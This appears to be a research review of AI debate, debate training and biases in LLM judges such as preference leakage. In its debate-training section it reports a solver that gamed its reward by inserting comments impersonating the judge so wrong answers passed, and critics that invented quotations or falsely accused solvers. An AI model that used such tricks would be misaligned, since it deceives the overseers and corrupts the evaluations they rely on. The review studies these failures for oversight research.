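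This is still a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, because it rests on only five pairings. Both parts held or failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. But the logic puzzles are useful evidence about prior knowledge, because Gemini 3 Flash became a better judge even though it could solve only 13% of them and so could rarely have known the correct solution.

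Debate itself may have contributed little to the gain. Almost all of it came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. The successful judges scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. Copying the critic, a milder form of OpenTrust, would produce the same result. The high rates of checking are evidence against pure copying, but they come from reviewing what the judges wrote, not from observing how they reached their verdicts.

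### Recording what judges believe before the debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for a judgment before and after the debate, which shows who changed their mind and in which direction. The naive baseline cannot show this because it compares a group of judgments made after a debate with another group made without one.

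The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who believes these never existed is likely to accept a false statement that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic, so that judges' accuracy would start near 50%.

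Each judge chose between two statements, rated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The experiments produced 507 human judgments under five conditions.

| Condition | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy, individual judges | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
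| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

In the fifth condition, people read a debate and then judged a different statement about the same topic. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance.

The main result is a rise from 41.3% (38 of 92 people correct) to 57.6% (53 of 92), but it comes from only one of the five groups. The 95% interval around the final score is about 47% to 68%, so that score is not clearly better than guessing.

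Chance may also explain some of the rise. People who guess both times score 50% on average the second time, even if they were unlucky the first time. The experiment had no group that answered twice without debate, so the size of this effect is unknown. The other two groups, which read debates before a discussion, started near 50% and improved by 11 and 4 points. Because all three groups improved, a real benefit is likely, but 16 points probably overstates it.

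### Language models on the same statements

When Carro and colleagues gave the language models the same statements without telling them what to believe, most answered correctly, so the models did not start near 50%.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
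| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2's accuracy improved by a small but significant amount. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, though the fall was not quite significant, and Gemma 3 4B no longer showed any of the knowledge it had started with. Carro and colleagues think the facts were probably in the models' training data, which left little room for improvement. They contrast this with Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the stories were hidden from the model judge and its accuracy started at chance.

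They also tried to create ignorant judges by instructing models to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. With false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 started at 13% and fell to 8% after the debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. They had told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. This makes the figures hard to interpret, because a model that knows the answer and is acting out a mistaken belief must decide when its character would change its mind, which a person who is actually mistaken doesn't have to do.

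### What a judge that starts at 85% can show

On 100 statements, a judge with 85% accuracy gets about 15 wrong. Only those 15 can show whether debate helps a judge find an answer it did not already have. Some of the 15 may not be real errors, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and no experts verified them.

The judge's starting accuracy can also decide whether debate appears to help. Suppose a judge starts with accuracy *s*, gives up a share *h* of its right answers after the debate and corrects a share *b* of its wrong ones. Its final accuracy is

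*s*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *s*)*b*

so debate improves the score only if (1 − *s*)*b* is greater than *sh*. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who had been very confident gave up 13.1% of their right answers after a debate and corrected 33.3% of their wrong ones. A judge with these rates would rise from 50% to 60%, but another with the same rates would fall from 85% to 79%. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of about 72%.

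Claude Sonnet 4's score could therefore have fallen even if debates corrected mistakes at a much higher rate than they created them. GPT-5.2's rise does not show that debate would help it with questions beyond its knowledge. Reporting *b* and *h* separately would be more informative than reporting the overall change, although *b* would still be uncertain because it would be based on only 15 wrong answers.

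A knowledgeable judge is better suited to testing whether a skilled opponent can persuade it to abandon a correct answer. Gemma 3 4B's fall from 72% to 47.5% is clear evidence that this can happen, and it matters for oversight because a supervisor will sometimes be right when the stronger system is wrong. Testing whether debate can supply knowledge that the supervisor lacks requires a judge that starts close to chance, as the model did with Khan and colleagues' hidden stories.

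## Debate training with a judge from the same model family

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most later experiments only tested whether debates help a judge. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which a model trained by debating. It became more accurate than a model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, and it kept that accuracy for longer. All the models belong to the Gemini 2.5 family. The reported PGR of 45% uses a different floor from the weak-to-strong experiments.

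### The training loop

The student was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already been fine-tuned on example responses. The judge was a smaller model, the public version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and stayed frozen throughout. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, each with a reference answer.

In the debate arm, the student plays both the solver and the critic:

1. The solver reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
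2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique. The word limit was 50, 100 or 150, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes go to the solver, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
5. The training algorithm compares several solutions to the same problem, or several critiques of the same solution, and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

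In the judge-only arm, the judge votes on the solution without a critic. In the third arm, which provides the ceiling, a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The critic is only a training aid, and Kenton and colleagues would keep only the solver's first response when the model is deployed.

### Rising reward and falling agreement

A solver can earn more reward by solving more problems or by writing wrong solutions that the judge accepts. The second route is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the reward. To detect it, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the reference answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

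MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

The judge approves *TP* correct solutions and *FP* wrong ones, and rejects *TN* wrong solutions and *FN* correct ones. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 solutions, of which 700 are correct at both times.

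| | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 630 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Late in training | 686 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

The solver earns more reward than before but solves no more problems. The judge is frozen, so only the change in the solutions can explain why its verdicts have become less reliable.

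MCC can also fall when the judge's behavior hasn't changed, because it depends on the share of correct solutions. A judge that always approves 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61 when 70% of the solutions are correct, but 0.49 when 90% are. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the share of correct solutions ranged from 66% to 75%, and over that range the same judge's MCC would fall by only about 0.02. A better solver might also make mistakes that are harder to spot, but that would not explain a fall in accuracy.

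In the judge-only arm, reward kept rising while MCC fell steadily. Accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One problem concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile as the boss adds nine letters, in order, during the day. Letter 8 is finished by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain. It assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon, but that letter may already be finished, or may arrive after some of the others have been typed. If *k* of the first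 seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which gives 704 orders. The judge accepted the solution, which contained remarks such as "Logic is clean" and approving comments attributed to the judge.

With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of declining. Slower training may partly explain this. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep them stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The three judge-only runs differed only in their random seeds, so they do not show how quickly exploitation would develop at the lower rate. The debate student reached its plateau about 40% of the way through training and then had a long time to start exploiting the judge, which counts against this explanation. A judge-only run at the same learning rate would show whether the lower rate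 accounts for the difference.

### Two floors for the performance gap

At their peaks, the students solved 72.6% of the validation problems with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with verified answers. Validation problems are ones that the students did not train on. Kenton and colleagues calculate PGR with the judge-only student as the floor:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

In weak-to-strong training, the floor is the supervisor's own score. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems when it attempted them itself, so the PGR of debate on that scale is

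(74.74 − 66.70) / (77.30 − 66.70) = 0.76

| Training signal | Peak accuracy | PGR, judge-only student as floor | PGR, judge's own accuracy as floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 0 | 0.56 |
| Debate | 74.7% | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Verified answers | 77.3% | 1 | 1 |

The 0.76 measures how far the student moved from its supervisor's level towards the ceiling. Training with the judge alone, without any debate, had already closed 0.56 of that gap. The critic added 0.20, which is 45% of the remaining 0.44, so the 0.45 is the useful figure for deciding whether to add a critic. The 0.76 is closer in meaning to the median of nearly 80% that Burns and colleagues reported on language tasks, although the tasks and training methods are too different for a direct comparison.

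The judge's 66.7% is an imperfect floor because it measures how well the judge solves problems, while the reward depends on how well the judge checks solutions. A judge may recognise a correct solution that it could not have written. In weak-to-strong training, by contrast, the student trains on the supervisor's answers as labels.

Both versions of PGR depend on a ceiling from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point lower, which is within its reported uncertainty, the PGR of debate would be 0.57 with the judge-only floor and 0.84 with the judge's own accuracy as the floor. More training problems might also raise the ceiling and lower the PGR. The student trained on verified answers did noticeably better on its training problems than on new ones, and it did worse on new problems when Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training data.

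Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate peaks higher than the judge alone at 99.87%. They warn that this is too high, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The higher peak is still likely, but a two-point lead from four debate runs and three judge-only runs is modest evidence.

### Where the reference answers influenced the result

The experimenters used the reference answers to choose the best point in each run, after smoothing accuracy over neighbouring checkpoints. They then pooled the results for each arm. This avoids reporting only the luckiest run, but chance still inflates the accuracy at each run's best point.

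Debate may benefit more from choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint because its accuracy stays near the peak for longer, leaving more good checkpoints to choose from. The published intervals imply that chance moves a single debate run's smoothed score by roughly one percentage point. Suppose chance has the same effect in every arm, and that debate and verified-answer runs each have five independent checkpoints at their true peak while judge-only runs have two. Choosing the highest score would then add about 1.2 points to debate and the verified-answer ceiling, and 0.6 points to the judge-only arm. Without this advantage, the PGR would be about 0.37 instead of 0.45.

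Choosing checkpoints with the reference answers also hides a benefit of debate. A developer without those answers could not tell when to stop judge-only training and might end up with a student well past its peak. The same developer could stop debate training at almost any point on the plateau and lose little accuracy. Comparing the two arms at their peaks therefore favors judge-only training, which depends more on stopping at the right time. The main claim, that debate holds its accuracy, depends on the whole training curve, not on which checkpoint the experimenters chose as the peak.

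That claim depends on choices made earlier in the project. Without a word limit, the critic learned to win by writing long critiques, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to exploitation of the judge unless developers restrict the players. They found that preliminary versions with draws or with a critic that did not learn were no better than the judge-only arm.

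On a task without an answer key, developers would have to find a suitable design without measuring accuracy. They could still notice some failures, since a critic that wins almost every debate suggests something is wrong. But a word limit that balances the critic's wins and losses may also stop it from explaining a subtle mistake, and developers could not tell that from the win rate.

### Public problems in a private dataset

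Kenton and colleagues describe their dataset as proprietary and similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. Some of the dataset's problems are public. The letter problem is number 15 in Art of Problem Solving's *1988 AIME Problems*. Another problem they print appears in *2010 AIME I Problem 3*, from LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, with its answer and a worked solution. The student and the judge may both have seen these problems in pretraining.

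That does not mean they remembered the answers. The letter problem dates from 1988, yet the solver got it wrong and the judge failed to notice. If the judge remembered an answer, it could compare it with the solver's, and persuasion would matter less. The judge would then look more robust in both the judge-only and debate arms, and debate's advantage might look smaller.

The judge may also have an advantage on problems it has never seen, through a form of pretraining leakage that affects the supervisor. Kenton and colleagues note that many of current models' strongest abilities come from training on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check success. If Flash Lite had such training, it judges using what it learned from earlier ground truth on the same kind of task. A model judging open-ended research would not have had this preparation.

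The experimenters split the dataset at random into equal training and validation halves, which can put close variants of one problem in both halves. Only the ceiling student, which was trained on verified answers, learned from reference answers, so this leakage would probably raise its score the most and make PGR too low. The student is also tested only on the kind of problem it trained on, so the results cannot show whether debate would protect the judge on a different subject.

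### Is a related judge realistic?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and student share similar architectures and training distributions. A person supervising a superhuman system would not share these with it, so other kinds of failure might appear. They reply that AI development may also rely on related judges, with each generation of models helping to train the next. In their summary of the work, they call this their "current best-guess model of future AI development". In that model, people would design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging each output.

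This is a good reason not to treat shared descent as leakage in every case. If developers will use an earlier model as the judge, an experiment with two unrelated models would omit the shared descent that would exist in practice. But the experiment only approximates that plan, because Flash Lite is a smaller model of the same generation as the student, not its predecessor.

Because the final measurement uses reference answers, mistakes that the judge and student share may lower measured accuracy but cannot inflate it. But a related judge might understand the student's explanations more easily, which would make debate work better than with other judges. The experiment does not show which effect is larger.

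Debate is especially vulnerable to shared blind spots because the solver and critic are the same model with different prompts. A mistake that the model cannot detect will probably get past both the critic and a related judge. Kenton and colleagues tested the model's ability to detect mistakes by using reference answers to train a critic to classify solutions from a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash solver. The critic learned to do this reasonably well, which suggests that the model can detect many of its own mistakes. When they instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it learned slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too inconsistent to learn from or too hard for the critic to change.

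Realism is a weaker reason to use a related judge on tasks without reference answers, where Kenton and colleagues want to test debate next. They suggest using a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. If that model also comes from the Gemini family, mistakes shared by all the models would count as successes. A related judge may be realistic during training, but the final measurement needs a source of answers that does not share the judge's errors.

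### Gaps created by weakening a model

In the main experiment, the student began slightly below the judge's 66.7% and overtook it during training. Neither model had mastered the problems. Kenton and colleagues contrast this with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which a Qwen3-30B-A3B student trained on MATH, an older set of competition problems. That student could already solve most of the problems and was good at judging solutions. Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues think this limit was meant to give the student room to improve.

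When the gap is created this way, the student may already know how to solve the problems and only need to learn to finish within the limit. Its accuracy can then rise a lot even if the judge's verdicts contain little mathematical information. Kenton and colleagues' own experiment with misleading instructions shows how easily training can reverse such a loss. They told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, which greatly reduced its initial accuracy. Training restored accuracy to about the usual peak in both the judge-only and debate arms, because the solver learned to ignore the instruction.

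In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems alone. The student trained with only the judge then exploited it very quickly. Debate slowed this down, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With that reply, the student came close to the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and an ordinary debate.

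This supports the idea that a weaker judge benefits more from debate, but a judge that has no time to think differs from one that lacks the relevant knowledge. The weakened Flash Lite still had everything it had learned about mathematics, so a short hint from the solver or critic might be enough. A person facing a superhuman argument might need to learn the subject first. The critic in this experiment also invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it.

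### Judges from other families

Using a judge from another model family would show whether debate's benefit depends on the judge and student being related. The most informative comparison would train the same student with a related judge and an unrelated one, chosen so that both are equally good at checking the student's solutions before training starts. If debate stayed accurate with both judges, the shared family would be an unlikely explanation for the benefit. If it worked only with the related judge, the result would apply mainly to developers who use each model's predecessor as its judge.

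Some researchers have used unrelated judges, but they did not make this comparison. Wells and colleagues trained their Qwen student with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Debate produced a more accurate solver than judge-only training did, but a less accurate one than training on verified answers. The critic also learned to attack correct solutions in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more of those solutions. In a 2026 review of debate research, Carro and colleagues describe preventing this kind of exploitation as an open challenge.

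Wells and colleagues also used the original Qwen model as a judge. The critic exploited it more slowly than the Llama judge, but the three kinds of training were hard to tell apart by accuracy. The Qwen judge was both related to the student and much better than Llama at checking solutions, so the difference between the judges cannot be attributed to model family. The published curves come from a single random seed.

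Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, tested judges from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families with debaters based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without training the debaters, it generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each player chose the response the judge liked best from a smaller sample. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's approval alone raised that approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this problem, so a critic can protect a judge from a different model family than the debaters.

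Choosing stronger critiques made no clear difference to accuracy in these tests. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' view that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The explanation may be that selecting from a fixed set of responses puts much less pressure on the judge than thousands of training updates, which can teach a solver tricks that were in none of its original responses. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems in its main tests, required its judges to answer in a single token without reasoning, and had no judge from the debaters' own family for comparison.

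Elasky and colleagues tested debate without training in five pairings, but each used a debater and judge from the same developer, so their results do not fill this gap either. Debate training has worked to some extent with an unrelated judge, but nobody has yet measured how much of its benefit depends on the debater and judge being related.

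## AI judges that score students trained on a related model's data

Kenton and colleagues could check their debate students against reference answers. Open-ended tasks such as writing or giving advice have none, so experimenters usually use a language model as the judge. Often the same model, or a closely related one, also wrote the student's training data. The student then picks up that model's habits, and a judge with the same habits may overrate it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem.

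### How a judge can be related to the training data

Preference leakage involves three models. A generator writes responses to a set of prompts, a student trains on those responses, and a judge scores the student's answers to new questions. Leakage occurs when the judge scores the student too highly because the judge is related to the generator. This can happen even if the student has never seen the test questions, in which case a search for contamination would find nothing.

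The judge and the data generator are most closely related when they are the same model. In an inheritance relation, developers built one from the other, by fine-tuning it or by training a new model on its outputs. The loosest relation is between models in the same family, such as two sizes or versions of GPT.

### The preference leakage score

To measure leakage, Li and colleagues take two generators and train one student on each generator's responses. Both generators then act as judges and compare the two students' answers to the same questions. For each student, the calculation compares the win rate from its own judge with the average of its win rates from both judges:

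student's excess = (own judge's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate

The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. If each student wins 60% of the time under its related judge and 40% under the other judge, its average win rate is 50% and its excess is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. Since both students have the same excess, the score is also 20%.

In one real case, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 judged two students, one trained on each model's data. GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins, while Gemini gave that student 36.8% and its own student 63.2%. GPT-4o's win rate for its own student was 19.9% above the two judges' average for that student, and Gemini's was 16.9% above the average for its student. The mean of these two excesses gives a score of 18.4%.

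If there are no ties, the formula simplifies. Let *D* be the difference between the win rates that the two judges give the first student, and *a* the average of those win rates. Then

score = *D* / [4*a*(1 − *a*)]

When the students are evenly matched, *a* is 0.5 and the score equals *D*, so a score of 20% means that the judges' win rates differ by 20 percentage points. When one student is much stronger, the same score reflects a smaller disagreement. If the weaker student wins 20% of comparisons on average, a difference of 12.8 points gives a score of 20%.

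### Three generators and two students

The generators and judges were GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and AI feedback. Li and colleagues used the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B as students because the chat versions might already have learned from another model's responses. They compared the students on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, and on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0.

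| Generators and judges | Student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | Mistral | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | Qwen | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | Mistral | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Llama and Gemini | Qwen | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | Mistral | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | Qwen | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

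Every large score in this table involves Gemini, although Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage is widespread. They later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth generator and judge. Pairing Claude with GPT-4o or Gemini produced average scores between 10% and 15%, while pairing it with Llama produced −3.5% for one student and 0.9% for the other. The effect therefore occurs without Gemini, but its size depends heavily on which two models the experimenter compares.

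Li and colleagues got nearly the same scores when they repeated the measurement, but rewording the judge's instructions had a larger effect. A reworded prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, though it changed the AlpacaEval score by only two points.

### When leakage is strongest

Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests only on the Mistral students trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini, a pair with strong leakage. The results are therefore better evidence about which factors affect leakage than about how large it usually is.

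| Relation between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model trained on the judge's responses wrote the training data for a new Mistral student. Most of the leakage remained even though the student was not trained directly on the judge's text. This matters for plans in which each generation of models helps train the next, because an evaluator may be related to a student through intermediate models that nobody checked.

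In the family tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the data, but other models judged. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro served as judges from the same series as the data-writing models, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges from a different series. The older judges' low score may partly reflect their lower ability. A judge that often guesses gives each student close to half the wins, which lowers the score whether or not the judge is biased.

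Li and colleagues also mixed the generator's responses with human-written data or with responses from many other models. The score rose as the generator's share of the mixture increased from 10% to 70%. They found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

The score depended heavily on the training method. The 23.6% came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the generator's responses. The score fell to 5.2% with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response in a pair more likely and the other less likely. In this test, the student wrote both responses and the generator only chose between them. When the students only saw four of the generator's responses as examples in the prompt, the score was −2.7%.

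The DPO figure is the most relevant to AI feedback, where the supervisor supplies judgments instead of text. It suggests that a model can give feedback and later grade the student with much less distortion than if it had written the training data. But the figure comes from one pair of generators, and DPO may have changed the students less than fine-tuning did. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that feedback can pass a judge's traits to a student even when it contains no text.

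Smaller students tended to have higher scores. Among Llama 3 students, the one-billion-parameter model averaged 26.8% and the eight-billion-parameter model 23.4%. The Qwen2.5 family was less regular: the three-billion-parameter model had the highest score, 35.4%, and the largest model still had 27.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur constantly, such as formatting. Ordinary contamination usually affects large models more, because they memorise more.

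Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming and writing questions. A judge's own preferences have less influence when a question has one correct answer. Leakage was also lower when judges cited completeness as a reason for their verdict than when they cited fairness.

### Bias or a real difference in quality?

A student may win more often because it is better. The preference leakage score allows for this by having both judges compare the same answers. If both judges give the better student 70% of the wins, the score is zero.

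The control works only if the judges are equally accurate. Suppose GPT-4o's student is better, and GPT-4o correctly gives it 70% of the wins, while a less accurate judge gives it 55%. Neither judge is biased, but the leakage score is still 16%. Li and colleagues' definition of leakage calls for judges of comparable ability, but Gemini 1.5 Flash is a smaller model built for speed.

Poor accuracy cannot explain the AlpacaEval case, though. Random errors move a win rate towards 50% but not past it, and in that case each judge preferred its own student, which put their win rates on opposite sides of 50%.

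A difference in taste could still explain why a judge rates a related student more highly than the other judge does. One judge may prefer brief answers and the other detailed ones, and each student will have learned the style its related judge likes. On an open-ended question, neither preference is necessarily wrong. The gap in scores is enough to make comparisons between students unreliable, but it doesn't show which judge is closer to what people want.

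The score also doesn't show whether both judges are biased. If GPT-4o gave each student half the wins and Gemini gave its own student 70%, the score would be 21%, about the same as if each judge gave its own student 60%. A score near zero, like the one for GPT-4o and Llama, means only that the two judges agree. They could both overrate the same style, which is plausible because judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

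To check the AI judges against human judgment, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers on 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority verdict. Relative to these verdicts, Gemini was the most biased towards its students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. With only 100 questions, chance alone could move a win rate by about ten points in either direction, so the order of the three judges is uncertain.

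### What the judges respond to

The judges did no better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them which answers came from a model trained on the judges' own data. A small text classifier, however, was 82.4% accurate at identifying which of the three students had written an answer, so the generators had evidently left a detectable mark on their students' writing.

Li and colleagues then had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the answers to remove one kind of surface feature at a time while keeping the meaning. With GPT-4o and a newer Gemini model as judges, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. About half of the leakage remained, though part of each drop may come from the rewriting itself, which makes every answer a little more like Qwen's.

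They also looked for the effect on a public leaderboard. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 as its judge, while LMArena ranks models by people's votes. Among 41 models on both lists, three versions of Vicuna, a model trained on GPT output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. GPT-4 ranked one place higher. Such small shifts in a few models could easily have other causes.

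### Judges' preference for their own outputs

Preference leakage extends the older concern that a model acting as judge prefers its own answers. Early studies measured how often a judge chose its own answers, which makes any good model look biased even when its answers are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared the judge's scores with gold judgments, used as a proxy for the answers' true quality.

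*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this correction is incomplete. On questions that the judge finds hard, its own answer is usually wrong and it also judges badly. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half of the time, even without preferring it.

Their test replaces the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model and asks the judge to vote again:

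self-preference = votes for its own inferior answer − votes for another model's inferior answer

In a reanalysis of four earlier experiments, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. About half of the findings lost statistical significance.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Votes for its own inferior answer | Remaining self-preference |
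|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judges performed close to chance. The largest made far fewer mistakes, but more than half of them depended on which model wrote the answer. Differences in answer quality may still explain some of this. The test matches answers only on whether they are worse than the alternative, and a strong model's worse answer may be nearly as good as the alternative while a weak model's is clearly bad.

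Two other studies also found that apparent self-preference had ordinary causes. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), it disappeared after the analysis controlled for the quality of the judged material and excluded two of the ten judges, which could barely distinguish good material from bad. *PADMÉ* (2026) examined models that had helped build a benchmark and then served as its evaluators. Differences in their accuracy mostly tracked item difficulty.

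Evidence that judges favor models from their own family has held up better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families, with no judge rating its own text. The simplest measure of family bias, how much more support a judge gives its own family than the other families, closely tracked the quality of the answers (correlation 0.95). It made Qwen look very biased (16 points) and Yi, a family from the Chinese company 01.AI, not biased at all (−0.4).

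Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, as the preference leakage score also does. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The gap is 7.6 points in both cases, so the Yi judge was as biased as the Qwen judge, but the weakness of Yi's answers had hidden this. Across the four families, the gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. In a separate analysis, controlling for human verdicts on the same answers did not reduce the effect.

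Familiarity may explain much of this increase. Words in answers from a judge's own model family were about twice as predictable to the judge as words in other answers, and adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. The same mechanism could also explain preference leakage, even if the judge does not recognise the student, because a student trained on a judge's text will tend to write text that is predictable to that judge.

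### How well the remedies worked

Li and colleagues tested remedies on comparisons that people had already labelled. GPT-4 was the judge, and one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured the result by error bias:

error bias = share of the other model's deserved wins that the judge gave to the student − share of the student's deserved wins that the judge gave to the other model

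If the judge wrongly marks 30% of the other model's wins as losses and 12% of the student's, the error bias is 18 points. A bias of zero means the two error rates are equal, but both can still be high.

| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Having the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text before judging | 18.7 |
| Subtracting one overall estimate of the bias | 20.7 |
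| Estimating the bias separately for similar cases | 7.3 |

Only the last method, contextual calibration, helped much. It estimates the bias from a separate set of similar comparisons and adjusts the judge's verdicts accordingly. An experimenter needs to know how often the student deserved to win those comparisons, so the method is hardest to apply where people cannot evaluate the answers themselves.

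Paraphrasing did not help here, although rewriting roughly halved the leakage score in the earlier test, which used different judges and a different measure. Error bias also doesn't include a comparison with an unrelated judge, so some of the 17.8 points may reflect a general preference for Vicuna's and Alpaca's writing style that other judges might share.

A simpler precaution is to use different judges for training and evaluation. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) describes ranking models that were trained on one judge's labels and tested with another judge. A small model trained to imitate a larger one scored 0.771 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the larger model scored 0.577. The paper explains that the larger model had learned the training judge's quirks, which did not raise its score with the independent judge.

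### A critic stronger than the teacher

A gain from AI feedback can also be misleading when the feedback comes from a better model than the earlier training data did. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined the usual two-step recipe. The student trains first on responses from a teacher model, then on AI feedback from a critic, a judge that picks the better of two responses.

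In popular recipes, the teacher was GPT-3.5 and the critic was GPT-4. If the student improves in the second step, when it is trained on the critic's feedback, the reason may be that feedback is a good way to teach, or that the feedback comes from GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5. Sharma and colleagues separated the two explanations by also using GPT-4 as the teacher.

All students trained on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Students that received feedback used 10% of the prompts for supervised training and the other 90% for feedback, while the rest used all the prompts for supervised training. Each student's score was how often its answers to AlpacaEval questions beat those of an older OpenAI model.

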